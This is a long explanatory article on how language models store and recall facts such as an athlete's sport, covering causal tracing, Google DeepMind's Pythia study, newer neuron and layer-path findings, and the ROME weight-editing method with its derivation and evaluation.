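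Their other results also point to a large role for the MLP layers in Qwen. They ran a test based on causal tracing, which damages the name and then restores parts of the computation, and disabled the layers where the effect of restoration was most concentrated. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, disabling MLP layers reduced the effect by 84%, while disabling attention layers reduced it by only 8%. They argue that the test underestimates attention's role, because information can take another path when one attention layer is disabled. Together, the experiments support an early lookup at the subject's last token in most of these models, but they don't settle how much attention and the MLP layers each contribute.

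In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the MLP layers of an 18-layer model at Anthropic. The replacement is built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and only about a hundred of them are active on any one token. They can then draw a graph that shows how much each active feature adds to later features and to the final answer.

When they applied this to the same prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", some early features responded to specific tokens, while later ones represented more abstract concepts. Features for discussion of basketball also inhibited "football", so the model can favor the right sport by lowering the scores of other sports as well as by raising the score of the right one. The two routes to "basketball" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with the idea that the model adds together support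 from the name and the question.

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts, though the set excluded the easiest ones. When the researchers study a single prompt, they correct for the replacement's errors and check the graph by changing features and observing the effect. But even a corrected replacement may reach the answer by a different route from the original. The graphs also treat the attention weights as given, so they can show that information about basketball moved from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Jordan".

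*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still uses the basic account, again with the "Jordan" token as its worked example. The model combines features of the name at that token, an MLP layer supplies the associated fact, and an attention head moves the fact to the final position. The paper presents this as an idealised case and suggests that a single MLP layer could both combine the name's features and recall the fact. In Pythia 2.8B, however, the lookup was spread over at least five layers.

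## Whether single neurons or layers hold the fact

The five MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport in Pythia 2.8B contain 51,200 neurons. Identifying these layers doesn't show what each neuron contributes. A single neuron might activate on Michael Jordan's name and add "basketball" to the residual stream. At the other extreme, the fact might exist only in the combined effect of thousands of neurons, none of which means much alone. Google DeepMind's team tested two hypotheses between these extremes, ruled out the strict form of both, and did not find a full replacement.

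### More features than neurons

A separate neuron for every athlete would be easy to understand but wasteful, because ten neurons could represent only ten athletes. If each athlete instead activated a different set of three neurons, ten neurons could represent 120 athletes. Each neuron would belong to 36 of those sets, so its activity alone would not identify the athlete.

Researchers say a network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, or more than its vectors have entries, by letting the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a given type of decoder can still recover the features.

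In *Fact Finding*, the overview of the athlete project, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) expected facts to be especially suited to superposition. They reasoned that compression is useful because there are always more facts to learn, and that facts about different people rarely interfere with each other because the model never has to look up Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token. They guessed that GPT-3, with 4.7 million neurons, stores more facts than it has neurons. They acknowledged that 1,500 athletes alone would not force facts to share neurons in the lookup layers, but they expected Pythia to store more than 50,000 facts in total.

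### Neurons that recognise a full name in one step

The team's simplest hypothesis, which it called "single-step detokenization", was that many neurons each detect full names directly from the tokens and add the person's attributes to the residual stream. A neuron that covered both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would respond to (Michael or Tim) together with (Jordan or Duncan), so it would also respond to the made-up name Tim Jordan. It would add facts about both players whichever of them the text mentioned. But each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, so the correct facts would add up while the errors would largely cancel out.

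If this were right, none of the five layers would need another's output. The team tested this by cutting the connection between each pair of MLP layers, replacing what one layer passed to the other with its average over the athletes. Each layer could still send its output to the read-out heads. Performance fell significantly, especially when the team cut connections from layer 2, so later layers do use what earlier ones produce. The idea could still be right if layer 2 changes every name in the same fixed way, for example by doubling the vector for the surname, and later layers rely on that change without using any real intermediate result.

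The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact the model can recall about a person, because recognising the name is the same task whatever the question. The Google DeepMind team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could complete, including his sport, team, shirt number, the year he entered the NBA and the film *Space Jam*. The team replaced each neuron's output at "Jordan" with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each correct answer changed. It then checked, for each pair of facts, whether the neurons that mattered for one also mattered for the other.

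The correlation was very low for nearly all of the 36 pairs. The only moderate one was between the year Jordan entered the NBA (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. So if some neurons do recognise Jordan's full name, they supply only some of the facts about him. This evidence comes from a single athlete, and removing one neuron at a time can mislead if others compensate. Still, the simple hypothesis predicts high correlations, and the team found none.

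The team's last test of the hypothesis measured where the model first combines the two names. Take any number inside the model, such as a neuron's value, and compute

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Michaels) − (other Jordans) + (neither name)

where the last three terms are averages over many names. If the first name and surname make separate contributions that simply add up, the excess is zero. A positive excess means that the number responds to the combination. The neuron imagined earlier, which computes max(0, m + j − 1), shows how the excess can arise inside a neuron:

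| | Michael Jordan | Other Michaels | Other Jordans | Neither name | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the neuron's filtering function | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The team calculated this for real athletes, using every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. For each neuron, it multiplied the growth in the excess between the two rows of such a table by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 of layer 16, the main read-out head. It then compared the total with the excess in the final score for the sport. If neurons recognised full names in one step, the two should be about equal, but the median ratio was about 23%. Most of the effect of having both names therefore depended on earlier neurons, which combined the names before the signal reached the neurons that feed the read-out.

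The exact percentage is less reliable than its direction, because the calculation takes differences of differences and the team made several subjective choices about which neurons to count. The team reports that other choices led to similar results, and the damage from cutting connections between layers supports the same conclusion.

### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The team next hypothesized that the layers build on one another through "hash and lookup", in which early MLP layers produce a distinctive code for each name and later layers connect that code to a sport. In computing, a hash function turns an input into a code that looks random, so that similar inputs get unrelated codes. Early MLP layers would likewise give "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" nearly perpendicular vectors, even though the names share a token.

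This would solve the problem with summing two names, because a neuron could respond to the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Under this hypothesis, different neurons could also supply different facts. For example, one could respond to the codes of all basketball players and another to those of everyone who played for a Chicago team.

The surname-swapping test weakly supports the idea that the early layers' main function is scrambling. The MLP layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards treating a swapped name as unrelated to the real ones, well above the level for layers with shuffled weights. But every MLP layer does this to some degree, and the result would be the same if the layers were also doing other work.

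Two other predictions failed. One was that if the early layers only scrambled names, no probe could read the sport from their output. The team trained a new probe after each layer, repeating the test with ten different splits of the athletes. Accuracy was already better than guessing on the plain sum of the two names, and it rose fairly smoothly through the layers. It jumped more between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 specialises to some extent in lookup. The gradual build-up also appears in models other than Pythia. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated the probe analysis on three newer models and found that accuracy rose significantly across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

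Pure scrambling should also work equally well for any name, real or invented. But in Pythia, the MLP layers produced longer output vectors for known names than for unknown ones, and the difference appeared as early as layer 1.

The team had expected the strict version to fail. Even if a model at some point scrambled names without regard to their meaning, gradient descent would soon train the same weights to also add information about familiar people. In the remaining, partial version, early layers separate the names while also adding some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. The evidence fits this version, but many other results would fit it too, and the team concedes that it is extremely hard to falsify.

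### The baseball neuron

The search did find one neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is usually more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. Its ROC AUC for detecting baseball players is 89.3%, which is the chance that it is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport. A neuron with no information about baseball would score 50%.

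The neuron also affects the answer, raising the score of "baseball" and lowering that of "football" through head 20 of layer 16. When the team fixed the neuron's output at its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting the output to zero raised the loss to 0.559. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities for "baseball" of about 85%, 75% and 57%. This one neuron out of 51,200 thus has a large effect, but the model usually still gets the sport right without it.

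The neuron partly amplifies information already in the residual stream. Its input weights partly align with its output direction (a cosine similarity of 0.456, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles) and with the direction that head 20 reads as "baseball" (0.22). To test whether the neuron did anything else, the team removed these directions from its input. Its ROC AUC fell only from about 89% to 83%, so it must also use other information in the vector to identify baseball players.

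The team hoped to show that this other information was specific to each athlete, as hash and lookup predicts. The team removed from each athlete's vector everything that a weighted sum of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce, and gave the neuron only the remainder. The score was still about 60%. The team later decided that this proved little. If every baseball player's vector contains a shared "baseball" direction plus random noise, the noise in the other vectors can stop the subtraction from removing all of the shared direction. The neuron could then be responding to what remained of that direction.

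This neuron responds to more than baseball. On news articles, it was active in baseball-like contexts and, to some extent, on other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader suggested that "goal" fits a neuron that counts against American football, since goalkeepers belong to soccer. That doesn't explain "External". The heading could have come from an article about baseball, but the team could not easily identify the article. The neuron was also atypical, because most of the lookup was spread over many neurons with no such obvious role.

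### Why a memorised fact may have no simpler description

Google DeepMind argues that the team may have found no tidy mechanism because there is nothing simpler to find, though the team could also have looked in the wrong way. In a task of pure memorisation, one example doesn't help with the next. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team. Each feature of the input is therefore either specific to one person, such as being LeBron James, or shared but useless for the answer, such as having the first name George.

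A neuron partway through the lookup might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and other values for everybody else. This can be written as

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

The formula is exact, but it only lists the neuron's outputs. Each neuron is in effect a lookup table, and training has adjusted the tables so that their sum gives the right sport for each athlete. Such a list exists for any network and any finite set of inputs. In a network that classifies images, though, a neuron's list may have a shorter description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left", and edges help to classify images the network has never seen. According to the argument, if no shared property helps to predict the answer, there is no such shorter description to find.

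The team's results on artificial data were consistent with this. The team trained small networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising. Even with complete control over the data, the team found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia.

But the argument shows only that nothing in training particularly favours an orderly layout. A network with one neuron for each person would also be a lookup table, and it would be easy to read. Recalling athletes' sports is not pure memorisation either, since a probe on the two name tokens already predicts the sport better than guessing. The team compares such mixed cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a learner has to memorise "children". Researchers could hope to find the rule of thumb inside a network, but the exceptions might remain just a list.

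Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early layers as a large table that turns a name of several tokens into a vector, much as the model's first step turns one token into a vector. They suggested studying what that vector represents and how later layers use it. After six or seven months of full-time work on the project, they had essentially given up on working out how the lookup works, though they did not rule out that someone else could.

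Neel Nanda, who led the project, reviewed it around the end of 2024 and called the results fairly negative. He had come to think that problems of this type were "cursed" and that researchers should try other approaches, such as transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLP layers. Anthropic later used replacements of this kind to trace the Michael Jordan prompt. Nanda still trusted the project's account of the overall circuit more than most studies of factual recall, but he thought the project had taken too long and that little work had built on it. The researcher Lawrence Chan, replying to the original post, found it plausible that memorisation has no good mechanistic explanation. He hoped that understanding the parts of a model's reasoning that matter for safety doesn't require understanding memorisation.

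### What newer tools have found

Later work gives some reason to think the search ended too early. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports single neurons that seem to stand for particular people and places. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Earlier researchers looked for "knowledge neurons" tied to one fact, whereas this study looked for neurons tied to one person or thing across different questions.

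The researchers took 200 popular names from PopQA and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". For every neuron, they measured how far its activity at the end of the name rose above or fell below its usual level, and called this z. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

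They next multiplied the top neuron's output by a negative number. At −3, a score for how well the model recalled facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for selective effects of this kind, including those for 26 of the 48 people. But multiplying by −3 is much harsher than removing the neuron, because it pushes the vector in the opposite direction with three times the usual strength. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the Obama neuron would stop the model from recalling facts about him.

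A test in the other direction is more persuasive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average vector, and then activated the neuron for one person or place. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with under 2% when they activated the wrong neuron or none. For 41 of the 79 people, places and things, a single neuron was enough. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several strengths for each neuron and kept the best.

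It is less certain whether such a neuron represents a person or mostly a word. Misspellings of Obama's name mostly led to his neuron, and versions of "Paris" in other languages mostly led to the Paris neuron, which suggests that these neurons represent the person or city. But the published list gives one neuron for both Madrid and the soccer club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, so these neurons may be responding partly to the last token.

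The result is hard to reconcile with the finding that different neurons matter for different facts about Michael Jordan. The discrepancy may come from differences between models, since the causal effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other models that Yona and colleagues tested. They also tested only popular names. Alternatively, the neuron may identify the person without holding the facts. Yona and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the neuron gives access to facts spread over other parts of the model. If so, even a neuron dedicated to Shaquille O'Neal would not store the fact that he played basketball.

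Other researchers split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and analyze those instead of neurons. Each piece reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another, and has the same form as a term of an associative memory, vkᵀ. One piece can span many neurons. The researchers train the pieces to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found two pieces of the layer 0 MLP that were active only for Bryant, one at "obe" and one at "Bryant", and one that was active only for "Woods". Suppressing these pieces made the model much less likely to predict the right sport and had little effect on other facts, including 100 that they generated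 as a check. After they suppressed the piece for Woods, the model could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf. Recalling his sport from his name therefore seems to depend on different weights than recalling his name from his sport.

This is close to what the DeepMind team had looked for without success, but the test was much easier. A method used to explain only two sentences will tend to find pieces that distinguish them. "Kobe" alone also suggests basketball, whereas the difficult cases are names such as Michael Jordan, whose first and last names are each common.

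*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extended the method to a larger target, a complete model with four layers and 67 million weights. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 stayed in use. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tied each piece to the features it reads or writes and demonstrated the method on Qwen3-8B, which is nearly three times the size of Pythia 2.8B. Decomposing the lookup for all 1,500 athletes would test the DeepMind argument directly. If there were as many pieces as athletes, the lookup would be a list of separate facts, though one that researchers could read.

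In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), Stanford's Hazy Research group uses a formula, rather than training, to set the weights of MLPs that store facts, so it can say exactly how each fact is stored. This proves that a layer can hold many facts and still be fully explained, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent stores facts the same way.

### Several routes to the same fact

Recent models offer more extensive evidence about whole layers than about single neurons. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which layers have to process a name before a model can produce the right answer. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), with 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly.

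Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should lead to "German". The search for a minimal path runs as follows.

1. Take the vectors at the name after some layer and copy them into every later layer, so that the name gets no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" sets the end of the search.
2. Run the model on a similar name with a different answer, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.
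3. Feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a later layer, and give the layers in between the vectors for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. If not, try a smaller jump.
4. From the layer reached, make the largest jump that works, and repeat until the answer needs no more processing at the name.

In the table of results, "second path" refers to a repeat of the search in which the path could end at any layer up to the last.

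| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The length counts the starting vectors as one step, and layer numbers start at 0. LLaMA paths end at layer 4.61 on average, so their average length would be 6.61 if they skipped no layers. The actual average is 5.91 because they skip 0.7 layers on average, compared with 2.0 in Qwen. "Non-contiguous" therefore describes Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths use every layer up to the last one they need.

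In both models, nearly all facts need several layers, and the main path ends early, much as in Pythia. This is evidence against the idea that one layer holds the fact, but it doesn't quite show that the fact is spread over all the layers on the path. As Hochman and colleagues point out, a layer may be necessary because it retrieves part of the answer, prepares the name for retrieval, or converts the result into a form the model can read out. Pythia, for example, needs layers 0 and 1 to assemble the name but doesn't look up the sport there.

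The second paths run through deeper layers and make long jumps, averaging 6.46 layers in LLaMA and 10.4 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the start of the main path to the end of the second and still get the right answer. Several sequences of layers can therefore turn the same name into the same attribute.

The researchers repeated the search without the vectors for the second name to check whether those vectors had distorted the results, giving each skipped layer a copy of the last useful vector. The main paths hardly changed. The second paths had similar lengths but ended deeper, at layer 17.73 on average in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The amount of processing a fact needs therefore seems to vary less than where in the model that processing happens.

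The experiments also suggest that a single enriched vector at the end of the name is not always enough. When the researchers gave the later layers only the final vector of the main path and replaced all the earlier ones with vectors for the other name, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. So in many cases, later tokens also use information about the name from partway along the path. Some failures may have occurred simply because the earlier layers were giving the later tokens information about the wrong person.

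Hochman and colleagues state two main limits. Their search always takes the largest jump available and looks for only two paths per prompt, so it probably misses others, and the redundancy they report is a minimum. They also don't know whether the model uses the deeper layers in this way when nobody intervenes. Those routes could be leftovers from training that carry a fact only when an experimenter blocks the usual route. A further uncertainty is that the researchers kept every correct completion, so some paths may come from guesses based on how a name looks. In GPT-2 XL, such guesses depended on different layers than recall did.

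*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a paradox that this redundancy creates for editing. If a model can reach a fact by several routes, changing one layer or a few neighbouring ones should not be enough to replace the fact, yet such edits often succeed. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a step that the name has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. That would also explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best layer to edit is often not the one where tests locate the fact.

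## Changing an athlete's sport by editing the weights

If a model's weights hold the fact that Derek Jeter plays baseball, changing the right weights should make the model name a different sport for him without changing its other answers. Meng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL in 2022, more than a year before Google DeepMind's study of athletes. They first traced which internal vectors matter when the model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights of one MLP layer and checked what had changed.

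### Knowing a fact and saying it

A developer can train a model on "Derek Jeter plays basketball" until it repeats the words. Meng and colleagues count the model as knowing the new fact only if it also answers "basketball" when the question is reworded and still answers "baseball" for other baseball players.

These two signs of knowledge, generalisation and specificity, trade off against each other. A slight change to the weights may affect only the exact prompt the developer trained on, while a change strong enough to carry over to other wordings may also alter the model's answers about other people. An editing method therefore has to do well on both tests.

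Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test such edits. It contains 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert, and its prompts include "LeBron James plays the sport of". Each record also has two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about related subjects for whom the old answer is true. If an edit changes Jeter's sport to basketball, the related subjects are other baseball players. The researchers chose them because the model's vectors for them are likely to resemble the vector for the edited subject, so an imprecise edit is most likely to change the model's answers about them too.

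### Tracing a fact through three runs

To decide where to edit, the researchers developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the name, which removes much of the information about who the person is.
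3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

If P is the probability of the correct answer, the two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

A large indirect effect means that the restored vector carries much of what the noise destroyed.

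Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. Restoring some vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

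The researchers then restored only the outputs of MLP layers or of attention layers. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention. The MLP peak came from restoring layers 13 to 22, a window centred on layer 17. Causal tracing therefore identified a region of about a fifth of the model's layers, rather than one layer that holds the fact.

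Meng and colleagues also tested what the MLP layers contribute. They restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The lower-layer vectors identify the subject, and later MLP layers add the answer, which the higher-layer vectors already contain. The DeepMind team later found the same order of events in Pythia 2.8B.

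Some individual traces differed from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token, "Electric". In one trace about the instrument someone played, no layer was decisive at the name, and the model's answer, "piano", seemed to come from the word "performing". Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX looked broadly similar to those of GPT-2 XL, but the first attention layers mattered more at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights may store more of the facts in those models.

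### Deriving the edit

The tracing results led to Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which treats one grid of weights in an MLP layer as an associative memory and inserts a new pair of key and value. The derivation uses these symbols:

- W is the layer's second grid of weights, and W′ is the same grid after the edit.
- k is the key for the subject. It is the whole list of neuron values at the last token of the name, so one key involves many neurons.
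- v is the value that the layer should return for that key after the edit.
- K is a grid whose columns are the keys already in use, and V holds the matching values.
- C is KKᵀ, which records how strongly the existing keys use each direction and how far they overlap. (It is unrelated to the grid labelled C in the earlier formula for an MLP layer.)
- L is a vector, still to be found, that says what to add to the layer's output.

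Assume that training has already made W the best fit to the existing pairs, meaning that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a W satisfies

WC = VKᵀ

The edited grid should fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly v for k. The standard way to solve a problem with a condition of this kind is to find the W′ and L at which this expression is stationary:

½‖W′K − V‖² − Lᵀ(W′k − v)

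Setting its derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the original grid leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives the update:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the output the researchers want and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number. "Rank-one" means that the added grid is the product of just two vectors, although it can change every weight in W.

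The formula also predicts what happens to anyone else. For another athlete with key q, the output changes by

r(v − Wk), where r = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

For the edited athlete r is 1. For everybody else it should be close to 0.

To get k, Meng and colleagues placed the name after a few dozen short random openings and averaged the neuron values. They found v by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output at the name until the model gave the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes to how the model completes "Derek Jeter is a", so that the edit would change his sport but not what kind of thing he is. They then updated W, usually in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, and an edit took about two seconds.

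### Moving a baseball player to basketball

This example starts from the earlier two-athlete memory, in which O'Neal's key (1, 0) returns basketball, (1, 0, 0), and Jeter's key (0, 1) returns baseball, (0, 1, 0). With these two keys, C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so C⁻¹k is k.

To move Jeter to basketball, set v to (1, 0, 0). Then

L = (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 0)

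The update adds L to Jeter's column of W and nothing to O'Neal's:

| | O'Neal's column, before and after | Jeter's column before | Jeter's column after |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| baseball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| soccer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that Jeter's key is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with O'Neal's, and that W still gives both men the right sport before the edit. Suppose also that C remains the identity, as if the text used to estimate it favoured no direction. The edit still changes Jeter's sport to basketball, but r for O'Neal is now 0.6, so his output changes by 0.6 × (1, −1, 0), from (1, 0, 0) to (1.6, −0.6, 0).

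This leak would go unnoticed, because O'Neal plays basketball anyway. But suppose the key (1, 0) belongs to Babe Ruth, another baseball player. His output changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4, 0), so the edit moves him to basketball along with Jeter. This is why CounterFact tests an edit on people who share the old answer.

The factor C⁻¹ is there to limit such leaks. *Factual Association*, a teaching page (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), describes C⁻¹k as the "unskewed" direction of the key. If C comes from exactly these two overlapping keys, C⁻¹k is (0, 1.25). Its product with (1, 0) is zero, so r is zero and Ruth keeps his sport. This works because two keys can be independent when each has two numbers. A third athlete's key would have to overlap with at least one of them.

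Meng and colleagues estimated C for GPT-2 XL from 100,000 keys for all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The correction therefore reflects the layer's keys in general and doesn't guarantee that r is zero for any particular baseball player.

### How well the edits worked

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact and on zsRE, an older set of questions. The percentages below are for GPT-2 XL, with each fact edited separately.

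| | zsRE: new answer | zsRE: reworded | zsRE: unrelated fact | CounterFact: new answer | CounterFact: reworded | CounterFact: related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

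The fine-tuning rows show that a model can be trained to give a new answer to one prompt without learning the new fact. With a limit on how much the weights could change, the model gave the new answer to the original CounterFact prompt in 99% of cases, but to fewer than half of the rewordings. Without the limit, it did much better on the rewordings but lost the right answer for many related subjects. ROME scored 96% on rewordings and came close to the unedited model on related subjects. It did similarly well on GPT-J, scoring 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on related subjects, where the unedited model scored 83.0%.

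zsRE is the weaker test of specificity because it asks about a random unrelated fact, which even a clumsy edit is unlikely to affect. The methods differ by only about a point there. One competing method used a second network that had practised on zsRE-style edits, and it beat ROME on zsRE rewordings with 99.3%. When the researchers trained it for CounterFact, it scored 97.0% on rewordings but kept the right answer for only 5.5% of related subjects.

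CounterFact's scoring is also more lenient than it looks. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. After a ROME edit, the new answer led the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompt, but only 63 on rewordings. Before editing, the false answer was already more probable than the correct one in 22% of cases, so some edits didn't have to make the false answer overtake the correct one.

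Fifteen volunteers compared generated texts about 50 edited facts. They chose ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as those from limited fine-tuning, but found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

### Whether a successful edit shows where the fact was

Meng and colleagues also tried their edits at different layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest MLP effect. Edits to attention layers near the end of the prompt could produce the new answer but did not carry over to other wordings. The researchers took the agreement between the editing and tracing results as evidence that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

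That agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing locates a fact, editing should work better in the layers where tracing finds a large effect for that fact. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability an edit achieved:

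(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 changed them.

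ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing may have had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, with other measures of success, and in GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Knowing where a fact is should help with both, but tracing barely predicted success there either. Tracing predicted success best when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the name, which closely copies the tracing set-up, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

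Part of the original account still holds despite this result. Tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject as the best place to edit on average. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could hold a fact and training happens to use some of them. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override the contributions of several others. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information travels, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

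An edit can work through a part of the model that plays no role in normal recall. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing part of an internal vector can activate a dormant pathway, which produces the expected change in the output. They linked this effect to rank-one edits of facts and used it to explain why editing and tracing results differ. So even if changing layer 18 makes GPT-2 XL call Jeter a basketball player, layer 18 may not have stored the fact that he plays baseball. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, likewise argue that assuming each fact is stored in a few neurons may be too rigid.

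### Reversed facts and synonyms

Rewording a prompt such as "plays the sport of" leaves the athlete's name and the answer unchanged. Niu, Liu and colleagues tested harder variations in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* After they edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with ROME, the models gave the new answer to the original prompt in 96% to 100% of cases.

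The edit carried over to the reversed form of the fact in only 24% to 34% of cases. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, for instance, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

It is debatable whether the answer about Rome is a failure, because Rome could be the capital of both Canada and Italy. The answer about Ottawa is clearly wrong. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME works in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits. In the formula, the edit responds to the key for Canada, and a prompt that starts with "Ottawa" has a different key, for which r should be close to zero. This selectivity protects other subjects, but it also keeps the edit from reaching the reversed fact.

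In the synonym test, the researchers changed a person's field of work in the model and then prompted it for the person's occupation. If Anaxagoras, a Greek philosopher, now worked in linguistics, the model should output "linguist". It did so in 52% to 58% of cases. Both prompts contain the same name, so different keys don't explain the failures. They probably occur because gradient descent chose v to produce one particular word. An edit that makes a model output "basketball" as Jeter's sport may therefore fail to make it describe him as a "basketball player" or a "point guard".

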